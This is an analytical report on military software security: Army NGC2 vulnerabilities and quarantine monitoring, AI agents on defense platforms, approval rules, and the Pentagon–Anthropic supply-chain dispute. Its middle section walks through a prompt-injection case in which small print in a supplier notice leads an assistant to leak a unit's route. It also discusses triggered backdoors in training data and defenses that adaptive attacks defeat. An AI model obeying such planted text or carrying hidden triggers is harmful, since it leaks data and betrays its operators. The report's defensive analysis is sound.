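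Garciga's earlier written statement was more cautious than the headline on Collins's article, which describes the Army as resolving the risks "immediately". Garciga wrote about helping the program office and the vendor with "triaging" the vulnerabilities and putting "mitigations" in place. Triage sorts problems by urgency. A mitigation makes a problem less dangerous without necessarily fixing it, for instance by cutting a faulty application's network connection.

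Garciga's remark about one remaining application also provides little information about the platform, because every hosted application could have been repaired while users still had access to all the data. Later in October, Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, the Army's senior staff officer for networks, still described finer access control as a goal. "How do we get attribute-based access control?" Rey asked at a media roundtable, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. He also asked how the Army should tag and label its data. His questions suggest only that this more precise system was unfinished. The Army may already have introduced simple roles, since they take much less work than labelling all the data.

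Garciga presented the memo as part of a process that helped the Army find and reduce risks early. That is partly fair, because an authorizing official is supposed to write blunt memos and a prototype is the right place to find such faults. Rey similarly said in MeriTalk's *Army Sprints to Deploy Next Gen C2 in 30 Months* that the risks in the division's first applications had been identified and mitigated early in development. But a good early process would have assessed the applications before the platform hosted them.

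According to dev.ua, Army officials said the fixes allowed an exercise called Ivy Sting to go ahead "without delay" on 15 September, ten days after the memo. Engineers may have fixed the worst problems by then, or someone may have accepted them for a limited exercise.

### What had changed by August 2026

Joseph Welch, who led NGC2, said in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025) that by November 2025 the Army could bring new tools into the accredited environment in days, a process that would normally take nearly a year. Given the complaint of a rush in an earlier memo, the faster process is an improvement only if the checks did not become weaker.

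Army officials described the checks to Axios in August 2026. Welch said every application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before entering the operational environment. Rey said security teams also scanned software continuously while it was in use. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the commander of Army Cyber Command, said his command had assessed the platform's defences during tests over the previous year and passed its findings to the developers.

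Army leaders also told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning and kept out vendors that could not meet the requirements. That may describe the platform in 2026, but it is hard to reconcile with the prototype of September 2025, which was hosting applications that the Army had not assessed.

The most concrete evidence of change comes from testing, when monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an intruder had compromised it. Lt. Col. Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division described the event to Axios, which did not name the application or report what the investigators concluded.

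If Rangel's account is right, the platform can now monitor how an application behaves and quarantine it automatically. That is a real improvement, because the Army previously could not see what users were doing on the platform. But one quarantine does not show how well the monitoring works. The tools may have caught an intrusion that the entry checks missed or that happened afterwards, or they may have cut users off from an application that had not been compromised. Nobody outside the Army can tell how many suspicious events the tools missed.

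The Army has described at some length how it checks software, and the quarantine shows that it monitors applications. Officials have said much less about who can see what, the complaint in the memo that Chiulli put most bluntly. Axios mentions "layered security controls" behind the single log-in but does not explain what an ordinary user can access.

### What remains unverified in public

All the public statements that the faults have been fixed come from Army officials or companies that sell parts of NGC2. They may be correct, but independent confirmation is scarce. In its August 2026 audit, GAO examined user needs, schedules and costs, not security. The audit cites an Army test report on an exercise in January and February 2026, which left the review of system vulnerabilities to future tests.

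One such test was due in May, during an exercise called Ivy Mass. Brig. Gen. Michael Kaloostian said in November 2025 that a full "red team", a group that plays the enemy, would attack the division's networks and radio links, and he promised a "full readout". The Army does not appear to have published one, and it has good reasons not to show adversaries its weaknesses.

It could still say, for example, whether testers with an ordinary supply account reached targeting data, without explaining how they tried. It could also say whether it has lowered the "very high risk" rating and whether the last vulnerable application Garciga mentioned was repaired or removed.

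Garciga was due to leave the post in June 2026, according to Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026). Chiulli, who wrote the memo, has since become acting chief information officer and is therefore well placed to answer these questions.

The Army is still under pressure to move quickly. When it declared NGC2 ready to scale in July, Secretary Dan Driscoll said the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough", the U.S. Army reported. That may be true for the Army as a whole, but each new unit adds users to the platform, and the harm from a missing access limit grows with the number of users and applications.

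### The cost of quarantine in combat

Soldiers in combat may be relying on an application at the moment it is quarantined, whereas in an office a quarantine usually disrupts someone's work for an afternoon. On NGC2, for example, artillery crews use the Artillery Execution Suite to direct their guns. DVIDS's *4ID Forges the Future of War* describes plans to run the suite in a container and connect it fully to the platform's data and other applications. Anduril wrote that crews using the suite in a live-fire exercise fired within seconds, while crews with older equipment struggled with delays. If this vendor's account is roughly right, a false alarm that quarantined the suite during a fire mission would take away that advantage.

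The older equipment may also be unavailable as a backup. MeriTalk reported in 2025 that the division planned to use none of its older systems at the large exercise the following summer.

Whether quarantine is worth it depends partly on how many alarms are real. Suppose a platform runs 40 applications and the monitoring tools wrongly flag each of them once in 100 days, producing 40 false alarms. If intruders compromise two applications in the same period and the tools catch both, only 2 of the 42 alarms are real, or about 5 percent.

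Let C be the harm from losing an application until investigators clear it, and D the harm a compromised application would do if it kept running in the meantime. Quarantine causes harm C every time. Leaving the application running causes harm D only when the alarm is real, so the average harm is D × 2/42. Quarantine is therefore better if D is more than 21 times C.

For the logistics application on a quiet day, the damage from an intrusion is probably at least 21 times the harm from losing the application. Losing the forecast for an hour is a nuisance, while a stolen delivery plan could reveal an attack. Losing fire-control software during a battle may kill several soldiers, and few intrusions would do 21 times as much harm, though one that let the intruder redirect the guns might. A single automatic rule for all applications at all times will therefore often be wrong.

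Combat also makes false alarms more likely, because monitoring tools look for unusual behaviour and much of what happens in battle is unusual. A logistics application that normally requests 200 records an hour may request 5,000 when a brigade has to move suddenly, which looks much like data theft. An enemy who learned what triggers the alarm could also set it off on purpose, disabling an application without breaking into it.

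Poor communications could then prolong the loss. The U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* explains that some vehicles act as hubs that run applications locally when outside links are weak or cut, and other vehicles use those applications. If the hub's monitoring tools quarantined an application, all the connected vehicles could lose it, and specialists at headquarters might be unable to connect to the hub to examine it. Soldiers might not know what had happened. During the 2026 exercise, some temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2 because of connection problems, and a quarantined application could look much the same on a tablet.

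Good isolation allows milder responses. The platform could cut the logistics application's access to new data but let the sergeant keep reading the last forecast, marked as possibly unreliable. It could block outgoing connections so an intruder can't send anything out. For fire control, the operator could set the tools to warn a human first and act only if nobody answers within a minute or so.

Someone also needs the authority to restore a quarantined application. Security staff understand the intrusion better, but the commander knows what the unit would lose without the application. Garciga told Federal News Network that the Army had given commanders more authority over their own networks, which would be a natural basis for letting them decide. A commander who overrides a quarantine needs to know what the application can reach, which would be everything on a platform without access limits.

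Even with sensible rules, soldiers will sometimes lose a working tool at a bad moment. During the exercise, some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as backups because they were still learning to use their tablets. They would be wise to keep these backups even once they know how to use the tablets.

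## AI models and agents as hosted software

The company now adds an AI assistant to its planning tool. An officer can ask in plain English which battalion is short of fuel, and a language model made by another company writes the answer. The Army has already scanned the tool's code, checked its components and limited its access to data. Those checks remain useful, but a scan of the tool's code does not cover the model's training or the text the model reads, both of which also affect the assistant's behaviour.

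### Models, applications and agents

A model on its own can only return an output, such as a sentence about a battalion's fuel. The application that calls it, such as a planning tool, collects the fuel records, sends them to the model with an officer's question and displays the reply. A wrong reply may mislead the officer, but it has no other effect until the officer acts on it.

An agent is an application in which the model's output triggers actions. If the officer asks an agent to arrange a fuel delivery, it might work like this:

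1. The software sends the model the officer's request and a list of available actions, such as reading stock records or filing a delivery order.
2. The model returns text that names one of the actions.
3. The software carries out the action, using the permissions it holds, and adds the result to the model's next input.
4. The model names another action, and the loop continues until it returns a final answer.

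The same model can power a chat window and an agent. The damage a mistake can do depends mostly on the list of actions the agent is allowed to take, which the application's maker writes and the model's provider may never see. Approval of a model for chat is therefore weak evidence that an agent built on it is safe. The official count of 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil does not separate agents that only answer questions from any that can change records.

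### Why code scans miss learned behaviour

A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them, which its developer sets through training. Static analysis can trace a dangerous route from a search box to a database because a programmer wrote that route in code. The weights contain no lines of code for summarising a supply report, so static analysis has nothing comparable to trace.

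Scanners can check the ordinary software that runs a model and inspect the model's file for hidden code, which some file formats allow to run when a server loads the file. A software bill of materials (SBOM) can record the model's name and version. An official cannot determine from this evidence how the model will answer.

Tampering with the training data is particularly hard to detect. The *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) describes how an attacker could plant a weakness that stays inactive until a trigger appears in the input. A model might summarise every supply report correctly except those that contain one particular serial number, and testers who never tried that number would not find the fault.

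Testers can only sample a model's behaviour, which gives limited assurance. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has about a 5 percent chance (0.999^3000) of passing 3,000 random tests in a row. So if a model passes all 3,000, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 requests. But if half a million people each sent it ten requests a day, one failure in 1,000 would mean 5,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the tests, and an attacker will look for requests unlike those tested.

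### How a document can misdirect an assistant

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in the material a model reads for its task, in order to change what the model does. It works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one stream of text. Programmers can protect a planning tool's search box from a similar attack by making the database treat whatever the user types as data, never as a command, but language models have no equally reliable way to separate data from instructions.

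Consider an assistant that can use both the logistics application and the planning tool on an officer's behalf:

1. An outside supplier uploads a delivery notice to the logistics application. In small print, the notice instructs AI assistants to include the unit's planned route in their reply.
2. The officer asks the assistant to summarise the week's notices and confirm them with the suppliers.
3. The assistant fetches the notice, and its text enters the model's input beside the officer's request.
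4. The model treats the small print as part of the job and asks to open the movement plan.
5. The planning tool finds that the officer may read the plan and returns the route.
6. The assistant puts the route into its reply to the supplier.

The assistant went wrong by using its access to plans for a task that didn't need it. Nobody stole a password, and neither application has a flaw in its code. Checking the assistant's permissions as well as the officer's doesn't help, because officers often ask the assistant about plans and it has legitimate access to them.

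The attack works only if the assistant can access private data, reads text from an outsider and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one stops the leak but makes the assistant less useful.

| Control | Effect in this example | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access limited to the task | The assistant can open only delivery notices, so its request for the plan fails | Some tasks need both notices and plans |
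| Rule on outgoing data | The platform blocks a reply to a supplier if it draws on a movement plan | The label on the plan has to follow the route into the assistant's new text |
| Human approval before sending | The officer sees the route in the draft and deletes it | An officer approving the fortieth reply of the day may not read it |
| Log of everything the assistant reads and does | Analysts can find every assistant that opened the notice | The route has already leaked |

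The first control is to apply least privilege to each task instead of the whole application. It probably gives the most protection for the effort, because it works even if nobody recognises the hostile text. Approval works only if the officer sees the exact message and recipient, not the assistant's summary of them. The log should record that the assistant acted for the officer. If it names only the officer, investigators may suspect the wrong person of leaking the route.

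### How well the defences work

Many developers have tried to stop prompt injection by filtering out hostile instructions or training the model to ignore them. Such defences can do well against a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can keep trying. If a filter caught 95 percent of attempts and each attempt were independent, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 99 percent chance of getting at least one through.

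In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's rules. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

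*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system designed to limit the harm when hostile text fools a model, as it sometimes will. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads the untrusted documents but cannot trigger actions. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against a set of rules before carrying it out.

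In the supplier example, the program would be roughly "fetch the notices, summarise them, send confirmations". The small print could not add a step that opens the movement plan, but it could still corrupt the summary, for instance by giving the wrong delivery date.

With its security guarantees in force, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the simulated tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, which covers settings such as email, banking and travel. An undefended system completed 84 percent. That drop in performance is modest for an assistant that handles delivery notices, but it could be larger in military planning, where the right next step often depends on what the last document contained. Neither study tested a military platform.

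These results support enforcing limits with ordinary software outside the model. Filters are still worth having, since they stop careless attacks and make others harder. But an authorizing official should not accept a filter as justification for giving an assistant access to both suppliers' documents and war plans.

### How GenAI.mil added ChatGPT and Grok

In February 2026, when GenAI.mil offered only Google's Gemini, OpenAI announced a custom version of its chatbot for the portal in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that an OpenAI official said in June that the company expected to launch in early July. ChatGPT Mil arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing. Grok joined the same day, more than eight months after the Pentagon signed an agreement with its maker. Vincent reports that a contract dispute had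 derailed plans to add Anthropic's Claude.

The fullest public description of the testing comes from a former defense official who took part in such tests and spoke anonymously to Nextgov. The official called preparing a model for GenAI.mil "arduous". DISA, the Pentagon's network agency, builds the environment where the model will run. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive systems, looks for ways an attacker could get into that environment or the model could get out of it. The team also has to find computing power, keep track of users' security conditions and anticipate what users will ask.

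A current official said that engineers had built the military version to be separate from the commercial one because users may enter controlled unclassified information. That separation protects the information from outsiders but doesn't stop a hostile instruction in a file a user uploads.

The Department of War release on ChatGPT Mil gives its IL5 accreditation and main features, but no test methods or results. The public can't tell whether the testers tried prompt injection, how often it worked, or which faults remained when an official approved the product. The former official described the general process, so even the division of work between DISA and the NSA may have differed for ChatGPT or Grok. The delay from early July to the end of August could equally mean that testers found something serious or that the paperwork or servers were late.

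How much the missing results matter depends on what the chatbots can do. The chatbots are for unclassified work, and Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they did not want models on GenAI.mil used in combat. If a chatbot can only write text for its user, a hostile file can mislead that user but can't send anything out. However, Grok offers "persistent projects" and reusable playbooks, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. A planted instruction in a document saved in one of these could affect later conversations.

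The Pentagon's release also says ChatGPT Mil will get "additional features sequenced over time". If one of them let the chatbot send email or change records in other applications, it would become an agent under the same name. Tests of the August version would then provide little assurance about the agent.

### The Tailoring Guide

The Department of Defense's most detailed public advice on approving AI systems is a guide whose second version dates from July 2025. The guide divides a system into the model and the infrastructure layer, which is the computing environment that hosts the model. Only the infrastructure layer needs an authorization to operate (ATO).

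Assessors instead put the model through a shorter process called Assess Only and add the results to the infrastructure's authorization package. The evidence should cover where the model came from, how its developer trained it, what the scans found and how it performed in cybersecurity tests. For the planning tool's assistant, that evidence would go into the package for the system that hosts the model. A commercial provider may not want to disclose much about its training data, so the evidence about training could be limited.

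This division of work is sensible because one assessment of a model can support many applications, but it makes prompt injection harder to assess. The small print in the delivery notice did harm because of the combination of the model, the documents it read and the actions the assistant could take, and an assessor who examines only the model would miss the other two.

The guide helps little with that problem. It lists "injection attacks" among the threats to deployed systems without explaining the term or mentioning prompt injection. It does recommend several controls that would have contained the supplier's attack, including least privilege and limits on where information can flow. But it says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence is enough, and military organisations may apply its advice as they choose.

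The guide also states that authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", though performance figures should inform their decisions. For an assistant, performance is hard to separate from security. A model that follows a supplier's hidden instruction has both performed badly and caused a security breach, and someone must be responsible for the result.

### What Instruction 8430.01 requires

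Paragraph 3.6 of the Department of War instruction on software covers AI, but mostly AI that developers use to write software. Developers remain accountable for code that AI generates, and a person must review AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. Teams must test AI-generated code as rigorously as code written by hand and record which models produced it. These rules would apply if the company had used AI to write the planning tool's search box, but they don't govern the assistant that officers talk to.

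Subparagraph 3.6.d gives the Tailoring Guide more force only when military organisations use AI services to develop the department's proprietary software. The makers of those services must have followed the guide's cybersecurity requirements, and the contract must guarantee that nobody uses government data or prompts to train public or outside models.

Subparagraph 3.6.e is the most relevant to hosted applications. It requires a military organisation to identify the risks of the particular use of "each AI-enabled capability" and set measurable benchmarks. The organisation must confirm before deployment that the results are satisfactory, then keep monitoring them while the capability is in operation. Because these duties cover each capability and continue into operation, the plain wording suggests that they apply to an officer's AI assistant, though a reluctant program office might argue that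 the paragraph's heading, "AI in Software Development", excludes it.

The instruction does not specify which benchmarks to use. An office could report that the assistant summarises delivery notices with 97 percent accuracy without ever testing whether a notice can misdirect it. An official reviewing the package should ask for the results of both tests.

The paragraph also bars people from entering non-public Pentagon information into generative AI services unless the services run on the department's systems and the department has approved them. A planning tool that sent each question to a model on its provider's ordinary commercial servers would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

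### The 2026 defense authorization act

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems. The section is part of the annual defense authorization act, which became law on 18 December 2025 and gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt the policy. The policy must address "adversarial prompt injection", model tampering, data leaks and several other threats, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. A report to Congress on the Pentagon's existing practices was due on 31 August.

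The Pentagon does not appear to have published either document. It may have delivered the report privately, as departments often do. The software instruction, which the Pentagon approved on the day the report was due, still refers developers to the Tailoring Guide for AI cybersecurity requirements. That suggests the new policy had not replaced the guide by then, though the two could coexist.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the companies that build, deploy, store or host its AI, and to write the requirements into its purchasing rules. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, should give protection similar to that of national security systems. The Pentagon must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down. The section sets a 180-day deadline for a progress update but none for the framework.

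The contractor framework is supposed to build, as far as feasible, on existing programs such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which the Pentagon checks how well contractors protect its information. In July the Pentagon suspended the phase of that program that would have required outside certification, but kept self-assessments and began a 60-day review (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Officials were still working through industry's comments in September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). An AI company therefore can't yet know which requirements it will have to meet, or who will check its compliance.

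Lawmakers have since proposed more rules. The May 2026 text of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a framework for quickly authorizing and deploying AI on the Pentagon's shared platforms, and a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The reporting program could be especially useful against prompt injection, because the operator of one platform could warn others about a document that had misdirected its assistants. In October, senators from both parties introduced a bill with new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

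### Should a model update reopen an approval?

If the planning tool calls a model on its provider's server, the provider can replace the model without changing the tool. The tool's container would keep the same fingerprint and SBOM and pass the same scans as before, and the officer might notice only that the answers sounded different.

The case for reopening the approval after a model is retrained is that the old evidence describes a different model. A small change in ordinary software usually affects a part that engineers can identify, but retraining can change a model's behaviour on almost any input. A new version might write better summaries but also follow hidden instructions more readily. An agent that used to give up after two steps might now be able to complete a ten-step harmful task.

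The main argument against reviewing every new model version is the delay. ChatGPT Mil took nearly seven months from the start of work to launch. If every version took that long and the provider released one every two months, soldiers would always be at least three versions behind. They could also be less safe, because a provider may fix a newly discovered weakness only in its latest model. Officials with so many reviews to complete would probably begin to sign them without much thought.

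Under the Department of Defense guide, adding a model to an approved system will "typically not require" a new authorization, but the team must scan and assess the model, and the authorizing official makes the final decision. If the risk posture changes, the system should need a new authorization. The guide does not define a change in risk posture, so two officials could treat the same update differently. Continuous authorization might eventually settle such cases, but according to the guide, the criteria for AI systems are still to come.

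Whether an official must review a model update before it goes live should depend on what the assistant can do and how it performs in tests. A new model for a chatbot that only drafts travel forms could go live once it passes automated tests. If the assistant can file orders or send messages outside the Army, an official should review the update first. Any new action, data source or hosting arrangement should also prompt a review, even if the model stays the same.

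The tests need to include attacks. The Army could keep a private set of 1,000 documents with planted instructions and run every new version on it. If the old version obeyed the instructions in 20 documents and the new one obeys them in 26, the difference could easily be chance. If the new one obeys them in 60, the official should re-examine it, even if users like its summaries. The Army would have to refresh the set regularly because attackers will invent new methods.

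None of this works if the provider can change the model without notice. The contract should require the provider to keep the same version in service until the Army accepts a new one, and to keep the old version available for some time afterwards. According to the guide, containers make it possible to roll a model back. The operator needs the provider's help to roll back a model that runs only on the provider's servers.

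## Who admits and removes commercial tools

An armed force decides separately whether to buy a commercial tool, authorize it, connect it to a platform and let a particular unit use it. The contract term that holds a model provider to one version usually comes from a contracting office, not from the official who accepts the security risk. A press release about any one of the four decisions tends to read as if the other three had followed.

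### Four decisions on three platforms

Public sources identify the decision-makers only in part. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) appears here under its old name.

| Decision | Maven | NGC2 | GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | CDAO, sometimes through Palantir | The Army program office under Brig. Gen. Taylor | CDAO and senior Pentagon officials |
| Authorize | An official whom public sources do not name | The Army's authorizing official, who in 2025 was Gabriele Chiulli | An unnamed official, after work by DISA and the NSA |
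| Connect | Palantir | Anduril and Palantir, which supply the data layers | DISA, which builds the hosting environment |
| Let a unit use it | The commands and services, which arrange accounts | The Army picks the formations, and commanders presumably pick among the tools | The Pentagon, which opened the portal to all personnel |

Contracting, security approval and admission to a platform often happen separately. Grok's maker had an agreement with the Pentagon long before Grok appeared on GenAI.mil. Claude, Anthropic's model, had IL5 approval from June 2025 but was never added to the portal because Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on a contract.

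The office that oversees a platform can also change. According to CSIS, from 2022 the CDAO paid for Maven's licences and managed its text functions, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced its computer-vision models. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered all oversight of the platform to move to the CDAO within 30 days.

Platform operators have no formal say in buying or authorizing commercial tools, but they do much of the work of connecting them to the platform. On Maven, the Pentagon planned to make outside developers subcontractors to Palantir. Operators also choose the components of their own products, so a program office that buys an AI assistant from a platform vendor may not have chosen the model inside it.

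Officials can reverse each decision separately. A contracting office can let the planning tool's licence lapse, an authorizing official can withdraw its ATO, the operator can cut its connection, and a commander can close the accounts. The public record has few examples of any of these, which is one reason the Anthropic case matters.

### What the rules require and what they recommend

The Pentagon's software instruction, 8430.01, lists six risk factors that a military organisation must address before it accepts a third-party component. For the map library inside the planning tool, they lead to questions like these:

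- Sustainment: will anyone still repair the library in three years?
- Source trustworthiness: where did this copy come from, and is that source sound?
- Dependencies: what other code does the library need, and on what licence terms?
- Security posture: can its developers show that they fix flaws promptly?
- Integrity protections: do they sign their releases, so that a buyer can detect an altered copy?
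- Foreign influence: could an adversary own, fund, contribute to or control the project?

The Department of War instruction requires officials to consider the factors but does not require a particular score. An official could find that two volunteers maintain the library and still accept it. The instruction's other terms vary in how binding they are.

| Term | Force | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
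| Address the six risk factors | Mandatory ("will") | How much risk is too much |
| Make vendors report critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities | Mandatory ("will") | The deadline, which the chief information officer sets |
| Design software as modular open systems, under 10 U.S.C. 4401 | Mandatory | How portable is portable enough |
| Obtain FedRAMP authorization and an ATO for an online service | Mandatory ("must" and "will") | Which weaknesses the official accepts |
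| Put data rights, data export and exit help into contracts for online services | Advisory ("should") | Whether the contract has them at all |

The duty to report vulnerabilities is narrow. If the planning tool's maker found a moderate flaw that nobody was exploiting, this paragraph would not require the company to tell the Army.

Under the modular systems requirement, which cites the federal statute on the subject, the heads of military organisations must design software for the greatest interoperability and portability. "Greatest" is hard to enforce without a threshold. The Army could confirm that the planning tool has documented interfaces and learn only at the end of the contract that moving it would take a year.

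That makes the advisory terms more important than their wording suggests. Contracts for online services "should" include export of data in non-proprietary formats, help with leaving the service, and the return and destruction of data. Without such terms, the planning tool's maker could return two years of plans as page images and charge for a more usable format. The clause also refers to other policy, which may be stricter.

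None of the six factors covers what a vendor allows its customers to do with a product. The instruction separately bans unapproved click-through licences and requires licence terms to address matters such as audits and privacy, but it does not mention limits on use. The Pentagon had already addressed those in a memo of 9 January 2026, in which Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

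### How Claude reached Maven

Claude entered the Pentagon's classified networks through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, the component that connects language models to Maven's tools. Palantir announced the offering in November 2024. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on those networks, and CSIS reports that Claude powered Maven's language features.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin on 27 August 2026, gives the fullest chronology. Lin ruled for Anthropic, but the two sides agreed on most of the facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the CDAO signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

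The companies supplying Claude to the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026 the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not technically enforce the policy or see how the Pentagon used the model, but the agreement between suppliers still limited what the Pentagon could properly do with a model on its own system.

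The dispute began in autumn 2025 over GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic it had to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to serve national defense, to obtain Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

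### The designation and its deadlines

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon later conceded in court that no statute supported that wider ban.

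The formal determinations are dated 3 March and rest on two laws. The first, section 3252 of Title 10, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. The second, section 4713 of Title 41, is part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. An appeals court named it as the basis in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

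On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered military organisations to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, or by about 1 September. The order also covered contractors' work for the Pentagon.

The secretary and the chief information officer used their higher authority to remove Claude, which overrode all four decisions at once. No public record shows an authorizing official finding a fault in Claude and withdrawing its approval.

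### The Pentagon's case

Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. A force that relies on a model has to know it will work during an operation. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Michael also described a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. If that is right, a commander under attack could have had to wait for the company to answer. Michael added that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and that the company had used the press to pressure the Pentagon during private talks.

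The Pentagon denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the Pentagon did not want autonomous weapons operating without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a supplier's policy setting limits on the armed forces, which it believed should come from the law and elected leaders.

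Thayer (2026) made a more moderate argument for the same side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute. Thayer wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that it creates operational uncertainty if it supplies a critical system and reserves control over lawful military uses.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic defended its two limits partly on technical grounds. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The company also believed that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible. It also objected on principle, telling the court that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

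Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Before the designation, he had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation Michael cited.

The company also gave evidence, which the Pentagon did not rebut, that it could not alter or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems. A new version of Claude replaces the old one completely, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test it before anyone uses it in operations.

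In response, the Pentagon's lawyers stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might secretly train a future version of Claude to follow its own moral judgments. That fear has some technical basis, because testers can miss behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. But this is true of every provider's models, and the Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models of its kind, so the remaining issue was whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic as a supplier.

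### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, one for each law. In California, Lin (2026) issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the section 3252 designation and both public directives. The Pentagon could still lawfully switch providers. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

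In April, according to MeriTalk, Anthropic could not hold Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. Defense contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it for other work.

Lin's final ruling in August went against the Pentagon on most claims. Under section 3252, the danger has to come from an adversary who might sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise undermine it. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not a company's open position on contract terms. Lin also found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond.

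The Pentagon had skipped steps as well. It asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. Its rules called for a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence, but it used one from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin also cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

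On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The 2018 law's wider definition covers manipulation by any person, not only by an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it could not do security work that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk under the statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

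Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, while Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

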